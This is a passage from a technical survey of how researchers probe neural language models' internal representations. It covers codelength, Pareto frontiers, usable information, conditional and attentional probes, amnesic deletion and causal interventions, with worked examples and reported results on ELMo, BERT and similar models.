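bits. A label with a probability of 1/16 costs 4 bits, and one with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01. This is the probe's cross-entropy, added up over the words. A huge probe that had memorised every label would bring it close to zero.

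But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so she also has to get it to him. The codelength is the number of bits this takes plus the number of bits needed to send the labels. The method applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. According to this principle, the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, including the description of the model. Researchers calculate the codelength from the probe's probabilities, without actually sending anything.

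### The variational code

Sharing a neural probe the obvious way, by sending its weights and then the labels, takes far too many bits. Hewitt and Liang's default MLP probe with two hidden layers has about 2.07 million weights, so even at three bits per weight, sending the probe would take more bits than sending the labels without it.

Most weights don't need to be exact, however. In the variational code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that need precise values and wide for the others. The codelength is

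L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

where E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. The first term is the price of the probe, measured by how far β has moved from the prior. For example, suppose that the prior for each weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight that has to be 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, costs 6.6 bits. A weight whose value doesn't matter can keep its prior distribution and costs nothing.

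Training minimises the whole sum, so a more complicated probe is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the first term. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights of zero, which also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need.

### The online code

With the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on an architecture, a random seed and a training procedure. She sends the first block of labels at log₂ K bits each. Both of them then train a probe on that block, which gives them identical probes, and Alice uses hers to encode the second block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each new block. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, the codelength is

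L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their embeddings)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ stands for the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 binary labels, in blocks of 100, 300 and 600, and two encoders to compare.

| Block | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| Next 300 labels | 300 × 0.3 = 90 bits | 300 × 0.9 = 270 bits |
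| Last 600 labels | 600 × 0.1 = 60 bits | 600 × 0.1 = 60 bits |
| Total | 250 bits | 430 bits |

The final probes are equally good, so ordinary probing would show no difference between the encoders. The code for B is 180 bits longer because, after 100 examples, the probe had learned most of the pattern from A's embeddings but almost none of it from B's.

Although the online code has no separate term for the probe, Voita and Titov estimate the probe's share of the code length by subtracting the bits needed to encode the labels with a probe trained on all the data. If that probe needs 0.1 bits per label, its share is 150 bits for A and 330 for B. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar difference, based on the final model's loss on new examples. The measure is meant to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability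 a language model already has from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one. If each example has its own random label, the measure is close to zero, because nothing the model learns from those labels helps with new examples. A control task should give a much higher value, since a label memorised for a word is useful whenever the word recurs.

### Codelengths for tags and control labels

Voita and Titov ran Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and control task on all three layers of ELMo, where layer 0 is the context-free word vectors. They used the default MLP with two hidden layers, which Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. Each cell gives the result for the real tags, then for the control labels.

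| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicts random labels more accurately than real tags, but the random labels need a much longer code. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is correct here and accuracy is not, but it would be fairer to say that the two measure different things. A word vector without context fully determines the word's random label but not always its tag, so an ideal probe could score higher on the random labels. Reaching that score takes a longer code because the probe has to learn a separate arbitrary label for each word.

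The control labels still compress well. At layer 0, the online code for them is 17 times shorter than the code needed to send them without a probe. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which applies the online code to a time-series model, predicts that a control task will not compress at all. That is reasonable when labels are drawn at random for each example, but not when a word has the same label wherever it appears.

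The variational probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. At layer 0, training cut it to 406 inputs and hidden layers of 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and to 427 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 137 units for the control labels. With 45 output labels, that leaves about 17,000 possible weights for the real task and 127,000 for the control task. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitable probe size by hand, whereas training determined the variational probe's size.

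Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real task in eight settings, but the control task had the longer code in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy (97.48 against 97.31 percent with one seed, 97.38 against 97.48 with another), but their codelengths stayed well apart.

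Across the ten settings, the online code for the real tags at layer 0 varied only from 163 to 173 kbits, while the code for the control labels ranged from 275 to 438 kbits. The real tags therefore had the shorter code in every setting, but the size of the gap depended on the setting. The narrowest probes had the longest control codes, presumably because they had too little capacity to memorise the labels.

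### Trained and untrained encoders

Voita and Titov then used the edge probe to compare ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above them. The table gives results for the first contextual layer, with online codelengths in kbits.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Code, word vectors | Code, trained | Code, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
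| Parts of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 | 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 65 |
| Relations | 75.2 | 69.1 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

The trained encoder gives a shorter code on every task. On constituents and semantic roles, the untrained layers barely improve on the word vectors, so nearly all the benefit of context depends on ELMo's training. On part-of-speech tagging, however, the untrained layers save 168 kbits, compared with 270 for the trained layer. Even a random mixture of neighbouring words evidently helps a probe resolve many ambiguous tags.

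Voita and Titov present codelength as showing differences that accuracy doesn't show. This is less clear when comparing trained and untrained encoders than it is for the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, accuracy is only 2.1 points lower with the untrained encoder, but the error rate is almost twice as high (4.3 against 2.2 percent), while the code is only about one and a half times as long. After pruning, the probes for the two encoders were also similar in size. For semantic roles, the hidden layers had 48 and 140 units with the trained encoder and 55 and 148 with the untrained one.

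The one exception to the general result is coreference at layer 2, where the variational code was shorter for the untrained encoder (54.3 kbits) than for the trained one (56.8 kbits). The online code was shorter for the trained encoder, at 55 kbits against 65. The exception may have arisen because the variational probe was fitted poorly on the trained encoder, where it reached only 90.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.2 for an ordinary probe. On the untrained encoder, the two kinds of probe did equally well.

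### Pareto probing

Codelength combines accuracy and complexity into one number, giving a bit of each equal weight. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measure the two separately. They train many probes on the same embeddings and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form a frontier. One encoder is clearly better than another for a task if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity.

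Pimentel and colleagues summarize the frontier with a single number, the area under it, which they call the Pareto hypervolume. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and the best probe has an accuracy of 0.5 once complexity reaches 0.2 and 0.8 once it reaches 0.6. The area is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52. They advise against reporting this number without the frontier itself.

They measure a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe reads from the embedding, or by the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which also depends on how large the weights are. For MLPs, they shuffle the labels among individual tokens, retrain the probe, and use its accuracy on the training data as the measure. Unlike the shuffled-label checks described earlier, this measures capacity, because it tests the probe on the examples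 it trained on.

A drawback of the nuclear norm is that it depends on the scale of the embeddings. If an encoder doubled every coordinate, the probe could make the same predictions with weights half as large and would count as simpler, although the embeddings contained the same information. This affects one of the paper's most striking results. By this measure, vectors that only identify the word gave the best accuracy for very simple probes, and in Basque, Finnish and Turkish they and fastText beat BERT on part-of-speech tagging at every level of complexity. But the researchers trained the word-identity vectors together with the probe, and the norm covers only the probe's own weights, so the complexity measure left out some of the learning.

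Pimentel and colleagues conclude instead that the tasks are too easy. Looking up each word's usual label in a dictionary gives the correct part-of-speech tag for 86 percent of English words and the correct dependency label for 68 percent. They recommend full dependency parsing, where the probe has to find the head of every word. On this task, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

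Pimentel and Cotterell later disputed the need for harder tasks. In their learning curves, even part-of-speech tagging was difficult when the probe had few examples, so they blamed the flat frontiers on a complexity measure that wasn't "nuanced enough".

### Usable information

Codelength and Pareto probing both put a price on the reader's complexity. Another approach is to state from the start which readers are allowed and then define information relative to them. Xu and colleagues do this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. If V is the family of permitted readers, the remaining uncertainty about a label T given an embedding R is the lowest cross-entropy that any of them can achieve:

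H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(T | R)]

The usable information, or V-information, is how much this improves on the best that the family can do without the embedding:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

The family V must also include functions that ignore the embedding, so that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

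The earlier example with coordinates a and b shows the difference. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the label is "yes" when exactly one coordinate is 1. A linear reader can do no better than give both labels a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. A reader with two hidden units can extract the full 1 bit. If the encoder adds a third coordinate that is 1 in the "yes" cases and 0 in the others, a linear reader can extract 1 bit as well. The mutual information is 1 bit with or without the third coordinate.

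Computation can thus create usable information, although the data-processing inequality means it can't increase mutual information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message contains as much Shannon information about its topic as the plain text, but almost nobody can use that information. The definition also distinguishes the encoder that copies its input from one that has already marked the parts of speech, provided that V doesn't contain a parser.

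V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that, for simple families such as linear readers, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. However, V-information limits readers to a chosen family without penalizing any reader within it, however many examples it takes to find that reader.

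### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* uses V-information to improve the comparison with a lexical baseline. The usual method subtracts the baseline's score from the embedding's:

score(R) − score(B)

where B is the context-free word vector. This goes wrong if R and B contain different parts of the answer. Imagine an embedding that records a word's tag only when the word is used in an unusual way, as "blind" is when it is a verb. By itself this embedding says little about most words, so it scores below the baseline, even though it contains exactly what the baseline lacks.

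The remedy is to give the baseline to both probes:

score([B; R]) − score([B; 0])

The first probe reads the word vector together with the embedding, and the second reads the word vector together with a row of zeros. The difference in their performance shows how much the embedding adds to the word vector for that family of probes. The first probe is given the word vector because the family is restricted. An unrestricted probe could recover the word from any embedding that preserves it, but a linear probe may not be able to.

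The experiments used linear probes and answered a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open about the layers of ELMo. By the usual subtraction, the first contextual layer provided 0.20 bits for coarse part-of-speech tags and the second provided 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from word information that had become harder to read. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part that the input layer couldn't provide lasted much deeper into the network. Conditioning didn't change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

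A conditional score is still hard to interpret without knowing how large the gain could have been. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. When he moved to noisier studies, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the most that a linear probe could have gained from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The embeddings provided about 95 percent of the possible gain in both cases, so the lower score is not evidence that they had become worse.

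### What the researcher still has to choose

All these measures depend on a choice that the embeddings don't determine. For codelength, one such choice is the prior, and Pimentel and colleagues object in *Pareto Probing* that a researcher can always "hack" it to favour certain probes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes more generally that a model can have a short description in one code and a very long one in another.

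If Alice and Bob both have the complete parser from the copying example before they start, Alice doesn't have to send it, and Bob can work out most of the tags from the copied sentence. The codelength is then short, so the copying encoder seems to make parts of speech easy to extract. Codelength includes what a probe learns from the labels, but not what was built into it beforehand. The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but it also omits this information, because Alice and Bob agree on the initial probe in advance and its description isn't counted. The omission matters little for a small MLP with random initial weights, but a great deal for a probe built from another language model.

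The amount of data chosen can also change which representation has the shorter code. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) repeated the ELMo tagging comparison with different amounts of data. With 461 examples, the word vectors had the shortest code, at 885 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) against 1,009 for the first contextual layer. With 474,838 examples, the first layer had a shorter code than the word vectors, at 52,649 nats against 92,403.

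Whitney and colleagues also construct an extreme case. The label is whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s in certain positions, and the probe isn't given those positions. One encoder outputs the right label with occasional errors, and the other copies the string. With few examples, the first encoder gives better predictions. Once there are clearly more examples than bits in the string, a suitable probe can solve for the positions and predict every label from the copy. With enough data, the second encoder can therefore give better predictions even though it does none of the computation needed to find the label and the first does nearly all of it.

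To remove the dependence on the size of the dataset, they ask how much it costs to learn a probe that is good enough. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the surplus description length counts only the loss above it:

SDL = Σ max(0, loss after i examples − ε)

In the example with 1,000 labels, a tolerance of 0.1 bits gives a surplus of 150 bits for encoder A and 330 for B. If another 100,000 labels followed at 0.1 bits each, the ordinary codelengths would grow to 10,250 and 10,430 bits, which are almost equal, but the surpluses would not change. A second measure is the number of examples needed to reach the tolerance. On ELMo, with a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the first contextual layer needed 237,967 examples and the second 474,838, while the word vectors never reached it. When there is too little data, both measures give only a lower bound, which avoids ranking the encoders too early.

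However, the number of examples needed depends on the chosen tolerance. At 0.1 bits, encoders A and B both need 400 examples, but at 0.3 bits A needs only 100. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures also depend on the probe and how it is trained.

One reply is that it is better to state such a choice openly. An ordinary accuracy score depends on the same kinds of choices. Xu and colleagues describe the explicit assumptions of V-information "as a feature instead of a bug". *Conditional probing* treats the probe family as a hypothesis about how the encoder stores a property, so a linear family tests whether the property has a linear form. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of measuring what further training can get out of a language model, and calls the constraints on that training "part of the measurement".

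This reply works if researchers state their claims relative to the probe they chose. For example, others can check the claim that linear probes can extract 0.2 bits that the word vector doesn't provide. Concluding that the encoder "knows parts of speech" goes beyond the measurement.

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) offers a different reply, which tries to make the choice less arbitrary by letting each encoder have the probe that suits it best. It scores every combination of encoder and probe by its Bayesian evidence, the probability it gives to the observed labels when averaged over the prior on the probe's weights. The evidence is low when the probe is too simple to fit the labels, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many other labellings. The evidence is closely related to codelength, since the variational code can never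 be shorter than −log₂ of the evidence for the same prior.

Across 28 tasks, random embeddings never beat trained ones by this measure. The best probe varied with the task and the encoder. A linear probe was enough for random embeddings, but BERT sometimes needed a non-linear one. On some tasks fastText did better than BERT. The search covered linear and neural probes with many strengths of weight decay, so the result depends much less on any single setting. Someone still had to choose which probes and settings to include.

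Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the family of allowed probes from a principle. They prove that, under certain conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer embeddings that differ only by an affine map, which is an invertible linear map plus a shift. Applying such a map to the embeddings should therefore leave the family unchanged. If the family must also be a finite-dimensional linear space, so that adding two probes gives another probe in the family, then it must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1. Degree 2 is enough for the example with a and b, because a + b − 2ab equals 1 in the "yes" cases and 0 in the others.

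The theorem rules out many arbitrary families, but it doesn't determine which degree to use, so the question of how expressive the probe should be remains open. The result also depends heavily on requiring the family to be a linear space. The family of MLPs with a fixed number of hidden units doesn't change under affine maps either, since the first layer can absorb the map. The theorem excludes it only because the sum of two such MLPs may need twice as many units.

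## The case for tying the probe to what the model can and does use

Lee and Kondor's theorem doesn't settle how complex a probe should be. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose another way to decide, which is to give the probe the same design as the model component that reads the embeddings. A component's design limits which functions of its input it can compute, so the probe's score estimates how much information that component could extract. This is usable information, with V as the set of functions that the component can compute.

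### An attention head as the probe

Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that read several tokens at once. For each token i, an attention head gives every token j a score and turns the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = (Krᵢ)ᵀ(Qrⱼ)

wᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ′ exp(αᵢⱼ′)

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are embeddings, and K and Q are tables of learned numbers. In the model, the weights determine how much each token contributes to the new embedding of token i. The attentional probe has the same form, but its K and Q start out random and learn from annotated dependency trees. It treats wᵢⱼ as the weight of an edge between words i and j. The probability of a whole tree is the product of its edge weights, divided by the sum of the same product over all possible trees:

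q(tree) = Π wᵢⱼ / Σ over trees (Π wᵢⱼ)

Suppose the sentence "Mary slept" has an extra vector for the root of the tree. "Mary" gives a weight of 0.8 to "slept" and 0.2 to the root, while "slept" gives 0.9 to the root and 0.1 to "Mary". The correct tree attaches "slept" to the root and "Mary" to "slept", so the product of its weights is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The only other permitted tree has a product of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the correct tree has a probability of 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. Longer sentences have too many trees to list, but the matrix–tree theorem gives the sum of their products directly.

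The score αᵢⱼ is a version of Hewitt and Liang's bilinear score h′ᵀAh, with A = KᵀQ. K and Q project the embeddings onto a limited number of coordinates, so an attention head can't use every possible A. Under the principle, a probe for a transformer's attention weights should therefore score pairs of words no more flexibly than the bilinear one. Hewitt and Liang's MLP beat their bilinear probe on ELMo, which has no attention heads. In a transformer, a gain like that would come from information that an attention head can't use to compute its weights.

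English sentences contain an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their trees on average. The attentional probe extracted 28.0 bits (90 percent) from layer 7 of BERT, 27.7 (89 percent) from layer 7 of ALBERT and 25.5 (82 percent) from layer 9 of RoBERTa. It couldn't recover most of the information from an untrained network with BERT's design, so the result depends on training. The 31.2-bit estimate comes from a deep network trained as a probe. If that network missed some information, the true percentages are lower.

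A weaker probe would have misrepresented what an attention head can do. When Pimentel and colleagues set K equal to Q, a restriction that attention heads don't have, the probe resembled earlier "structural" probes and recovered at most 23 bits in English. The restriction makes the score for attaching "love" to "blind" the same as for attaching "blind" to "love", so only the root can give the tree a direction.

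They then tested what BERT's own attention heads compute by putting the heads' weights into the tree formula without retraining. No head produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. BERT may still use syntax, since several heads might each use part of it. But the result does show that the 28 bits measure what an attention head could extract if someone retrained it to parse. The probe's K and Q were trained on annotated trees, whereas BERT's were trained to predict words, so some of the probe's success may still come from learning the task.

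### Which component counts as the reader

Under this principle, the choice of probe depends on the component that reads the embeddings. A language model's last step is usually a linear map followed by a softmax, so the matching probe for the final layer is linear, as in Alain and Bengio. If the component is expressive enough to extract everything the embeddings contain, the matching probe is the strongest one available, as in the information-theoretic argument of 2020.

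In the middle of a network, researchers still have to choose which component the probe should match. The embeddings at layer 7, for example, go to an attention head, to the full layer containing that head and an MLP, and then to all the remaining layers. Each of these would call for a different probe, and the last would call for a very expressive one. The principle replaces a choice about the probe with a choice about the model, which is an improvement because "an attention head could extract this" is a claim about a real part of the network, while "a two-layer MLP could extract this" may not be.

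### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain activity in the early 2000s, well before probes became common in language research. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) explains that they met the same problem, under the name "decoding from the retina". If a later brain region receives its information about an object through the retina, a sufficiently powerful decoder could identify the object from retinal activity. This wouldn't mean that the retina recognises objects, and the same reasoning applies to the copying encoder.

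Many neuroscientists have used only linear decoders, as a stand-in for what the next brain region can extract. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls this a decent heuristic, but notes that some neuroscientists find linear maps too permissive and others find them too restrictive. Ivanova and colleagues point out that many computations in the branches of neurons are non-linear, so a linear decoder can underestimate what a region can use. They make the same objection for language models, where most transformations between layers are non-linear.

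Their own recommendation is to let the research goal determine the probe's expressive power. They discuss five goals:

| Goal | Suitable probe |
|---|---|
| Find out whether a property is predictable at all | As expressive as necessary |
| Compare two descriptions of the activity | One that predicts the activity from each description |
| Find patterns to change in an experiment | No fixed limit |
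| Find out whether the next stage could use a property | One that imitates the next stage |
| Discover the form in which a network stores a property | A simple one, because its form is the hypothesis |

The disagreement over probe size comes partly from these different goals. Pimentel and colleagues' strongest probe suits the goal in the first row, while a linear probe that tests for a linear representation suits the goal in the last row.

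Some practical uses need only prediction. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of a classifier that diagnoses a clinical disorder from brain data. The patient needs a correct diagnosis, regardless of how much of the computation the classifier did. Similarly, if a probe monitors a language model only to raise an alarm, for instance when a user makes a dangerous request, its designers don't need to know whether the embeddings already contained the category "dangerous" or the probe constructed it from simpler clues. They do need to test the probe on the kinds of requests it will receive, because a probe that relies on an accidental pattern in its training data will fail when the pattern disappears. The distinction matters again if someone cites the alarm as evidence of what the model itself has recognised.

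### Readable properties that the model doesn't need

Even a probe that imitates the next component perfectly shows only what that component could use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether models retain properties that don't help with their task. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and classifies the hypothesis as true, false or undetermined given the premise.

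Ravichander and colleagues built a training set in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a model choose between the task's three answers. They trained encoders on this set and on an equally large sample of ordinary data, and then trained MLP probes to tell past from present tense. For an encoder that averages the states of a recurrent network, probes reached 82.8 percent accuracy when the encoder had been trained on the past-tense set and 82.9 percent when it had been trained on the ordinary data. Guessing would give 50 percent. They repeated the experiment with singular subjects and with singular objects. Across the three properties and four encoders, the two kinds of training data always gave scores within 3 points of each other. Memorised words can't explain the scores, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not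 carry it in the probe's training sentences.

Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on large amounts of text. When the encoders started with random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent with the full training data. A high score for a trained encoder may therefore reflect the pretraining of its word vectors and not the task under study. But the main result also held with random word vectors, at 63.1 percent for the past-tense set and 63.8 percent for the ordinary sample.

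In an artificial version of the task, the premise and hypothesis were strings of letters, and the hypothesis followed if it began with the same letter as the premise. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was unrelated to the answer, yet probes could predict from the embeddings whether a string contained one, with accuracy well above chance.

A smaller probe didn't solve the problem. Probes with anywhere from 10 to 1,000 units per hidden layer all detected the c, and larger ones weren't consistently better. A smaller encoder performed the main task equally well but left less information about the c for the probe to find. The probes in these experiments correctly detected a property that the embeddings contained, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model relied on it, and no limit on the probe's expressive power can prevent that mistake.

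### Removing a property

To test whether a model relies on a property, researchers can remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the directions it used from every embedding. For a single direction w of length 1, the deletion is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

They then trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until a linear probe did at most one point better than always choosing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered embeddings to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

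Deleting directions can do damage whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random ones. The table gives percentages for BERT's last layer. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94 percent of the words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, which makes prediction easy.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
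|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase beginnings | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could identify the beginnings and ends of phrases with 85 and 83 percent accuracy, compared with about 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet deleting this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them at the end. Parts of speech were still as important there, and deleting them did far more damage than deleting random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance, although six properties are too few to detect anything but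 a very strong correlation.

The paper's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that dependency labels are important for word prediction. Deleting dependency information meant removing 738 directions from BERT's embeddings, which have 768 coordinates, and this destroys almost everything in them. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57.0 to 4.7 percent whether they deleted dependency information or random directions. By the paper's own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. The finding for coarse parts of speech holds up in this setting, where accuracy was 33.3 percent after their deletion and 54.6 percent after random deletion.

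This method also led to a different conclusion about BERT's layers from the one Tenney, Das and Pavlick had reached. They had placed part-of-speech information in the early layers, where it first becomes easy to extract. Elazar and colleagues found that, with the words visible, deleting coarse part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered the model's accuracy by 41 points, even though probes could read that information with over 80 percent accuracy at every layer. The two studies used BERT models of different sizes, but the discrepancy fits the general point that a property can be easy to read in a layer where removing it matters little.

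The deletions remove only what a linear probe can find, so they share the limitation of the probes that guide them. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Those layers had evidently recovered the property from what was left. If a deletion has no effect, the model may therefore still be using a non-linear form of the property. An effect may also come from removing something else that is correlated with the property. A deletion also doesn't show where the processing happens. As Ivanova and colleagues note, removing parts of speech from an early layer would harm performance even if the model only processed them several layers later.

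Better removal methods reduce some of these problems. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiments with two alternatives to the iterative procedure. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average embeddings of the labels, and LEACE removes linear information while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Both passed the checks against random deletion that the original procedure failed.

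### Why deleting one direction proves little

Many studies delete only the direction their probe found, then take a large loss of accuracy to mean that the model needed the property and no loss to mean that it didn't. *Refit the Probe* shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the property in place. It tested transformers and other small sequence models on three tasks: tracking whether a count is odd or even, tracking a series of permutations, and tracking the depth of nested brackets. After the deletion, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

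The paper illustrates this with an embedding that stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, the deletion leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If the rest of the model reads the first coordinate, the model's accuracy falls sharply, and if it reads the second, nothing changes. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because the embedding still contains y in both cases.

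The paper then deleted directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 5 percent. Deleting up to 100 of the 128 directions removed between 78 and 98 percent of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting as many random directions removed less than 4 percent. These properties had seemed irrelevant because of how the earlier test worked.

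However, some of the larger deletions were also incomplete. For a recurrent network on the odd-or-even task, new probes still averaged 86 percent accuracy after 100 deletions. By the paper's argument, the network's near-total loss of accuracy shows that it needed those 100 directions, but not that it needed the property. In one run with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, a new probe scored 51.4 percent after 23 deletions, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but the model still solved the task. It must have been using something in that layer that linear probes couldn't detect.

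### The capacity problem in intervention studies

Deleting a property shows at most that the model needs it. Researchers can learn more by swapping a value and checking whether the output changes in the right way. The earlier sentence about the mango introduces Juana (A) and then Kristi (B). A simple algorithm would work out the order of the names and then choose the answer. Since the sentence ends with "Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is A, Juana. If it ended with "Juana gave it to", the order would be ABAB and the answer would be B, Kristi.

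To test whether a network follows this algorithm, researchers run the network on two sentences with different orders. They apply an invertible map φ to the embeddings from both, copy the coordinates that should hold the order from one to the other, and apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an embedding. The test succeeds if the network, continuing from this embedding, completes the mango sentence with "Kristi", as the algorithm would after the same change. Researchers don't know in advance where the network stores the order, so they train φ to make the test succeed. Like a probe, φ can therefore perform some of the computation itself.

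The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows how much φ can do when it may be any invertible map. It assumes that each input has a unique embedding at every layer, that the inputs are countable, that every possible output has some embedding at each layer that would produce it, that the network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in order, and that the network solves the task. Because each input has its own embedding, an unrestricted φ can identify the input and calculate the algorithm's variable itself, just as the parser did its own computation on the copied sentence. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return an embedding that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

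An expressive map can also hide differences between layers. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on two pairs of objects to detect when the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, an algorithm that compares the objects in each pair separately fitted the network well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which suggested where the comparisons took place. With non-linear maps, the same algorithm fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex maps achieved over 80 percent agreement even on networks with random weights.

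Testing on new examples provides some protection. The map for the mango task failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, so it had not captured a general way to represent the order of names. But the successful maps on random networks had also worked on new sentences that used familiar names. Success on new examples is therefore convincing only if they differ from the training examples in the ways that matter to the claim.

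Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the model stores the feature linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. In their experiments, linear maps' success followed the model's own ability during training more closely than non-linear maps' success did. They tend to see this as support for linear representations, but admit they can't formally justify that view.

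Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy in the late twentieth century. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, claims that a system carries out a computation become trivial. Geiger and colleagues respond by making such claims relative to a class of permitted maps, and they warn that a looser class can lead to too many claims about what a system represents. They also report that researchers had found no pretrained large language model that uses a variable stored in a non-linear form. This gives some support to linear maps, though most of the research they cite looked only for linear forms.

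### Linear maps can mislead as well

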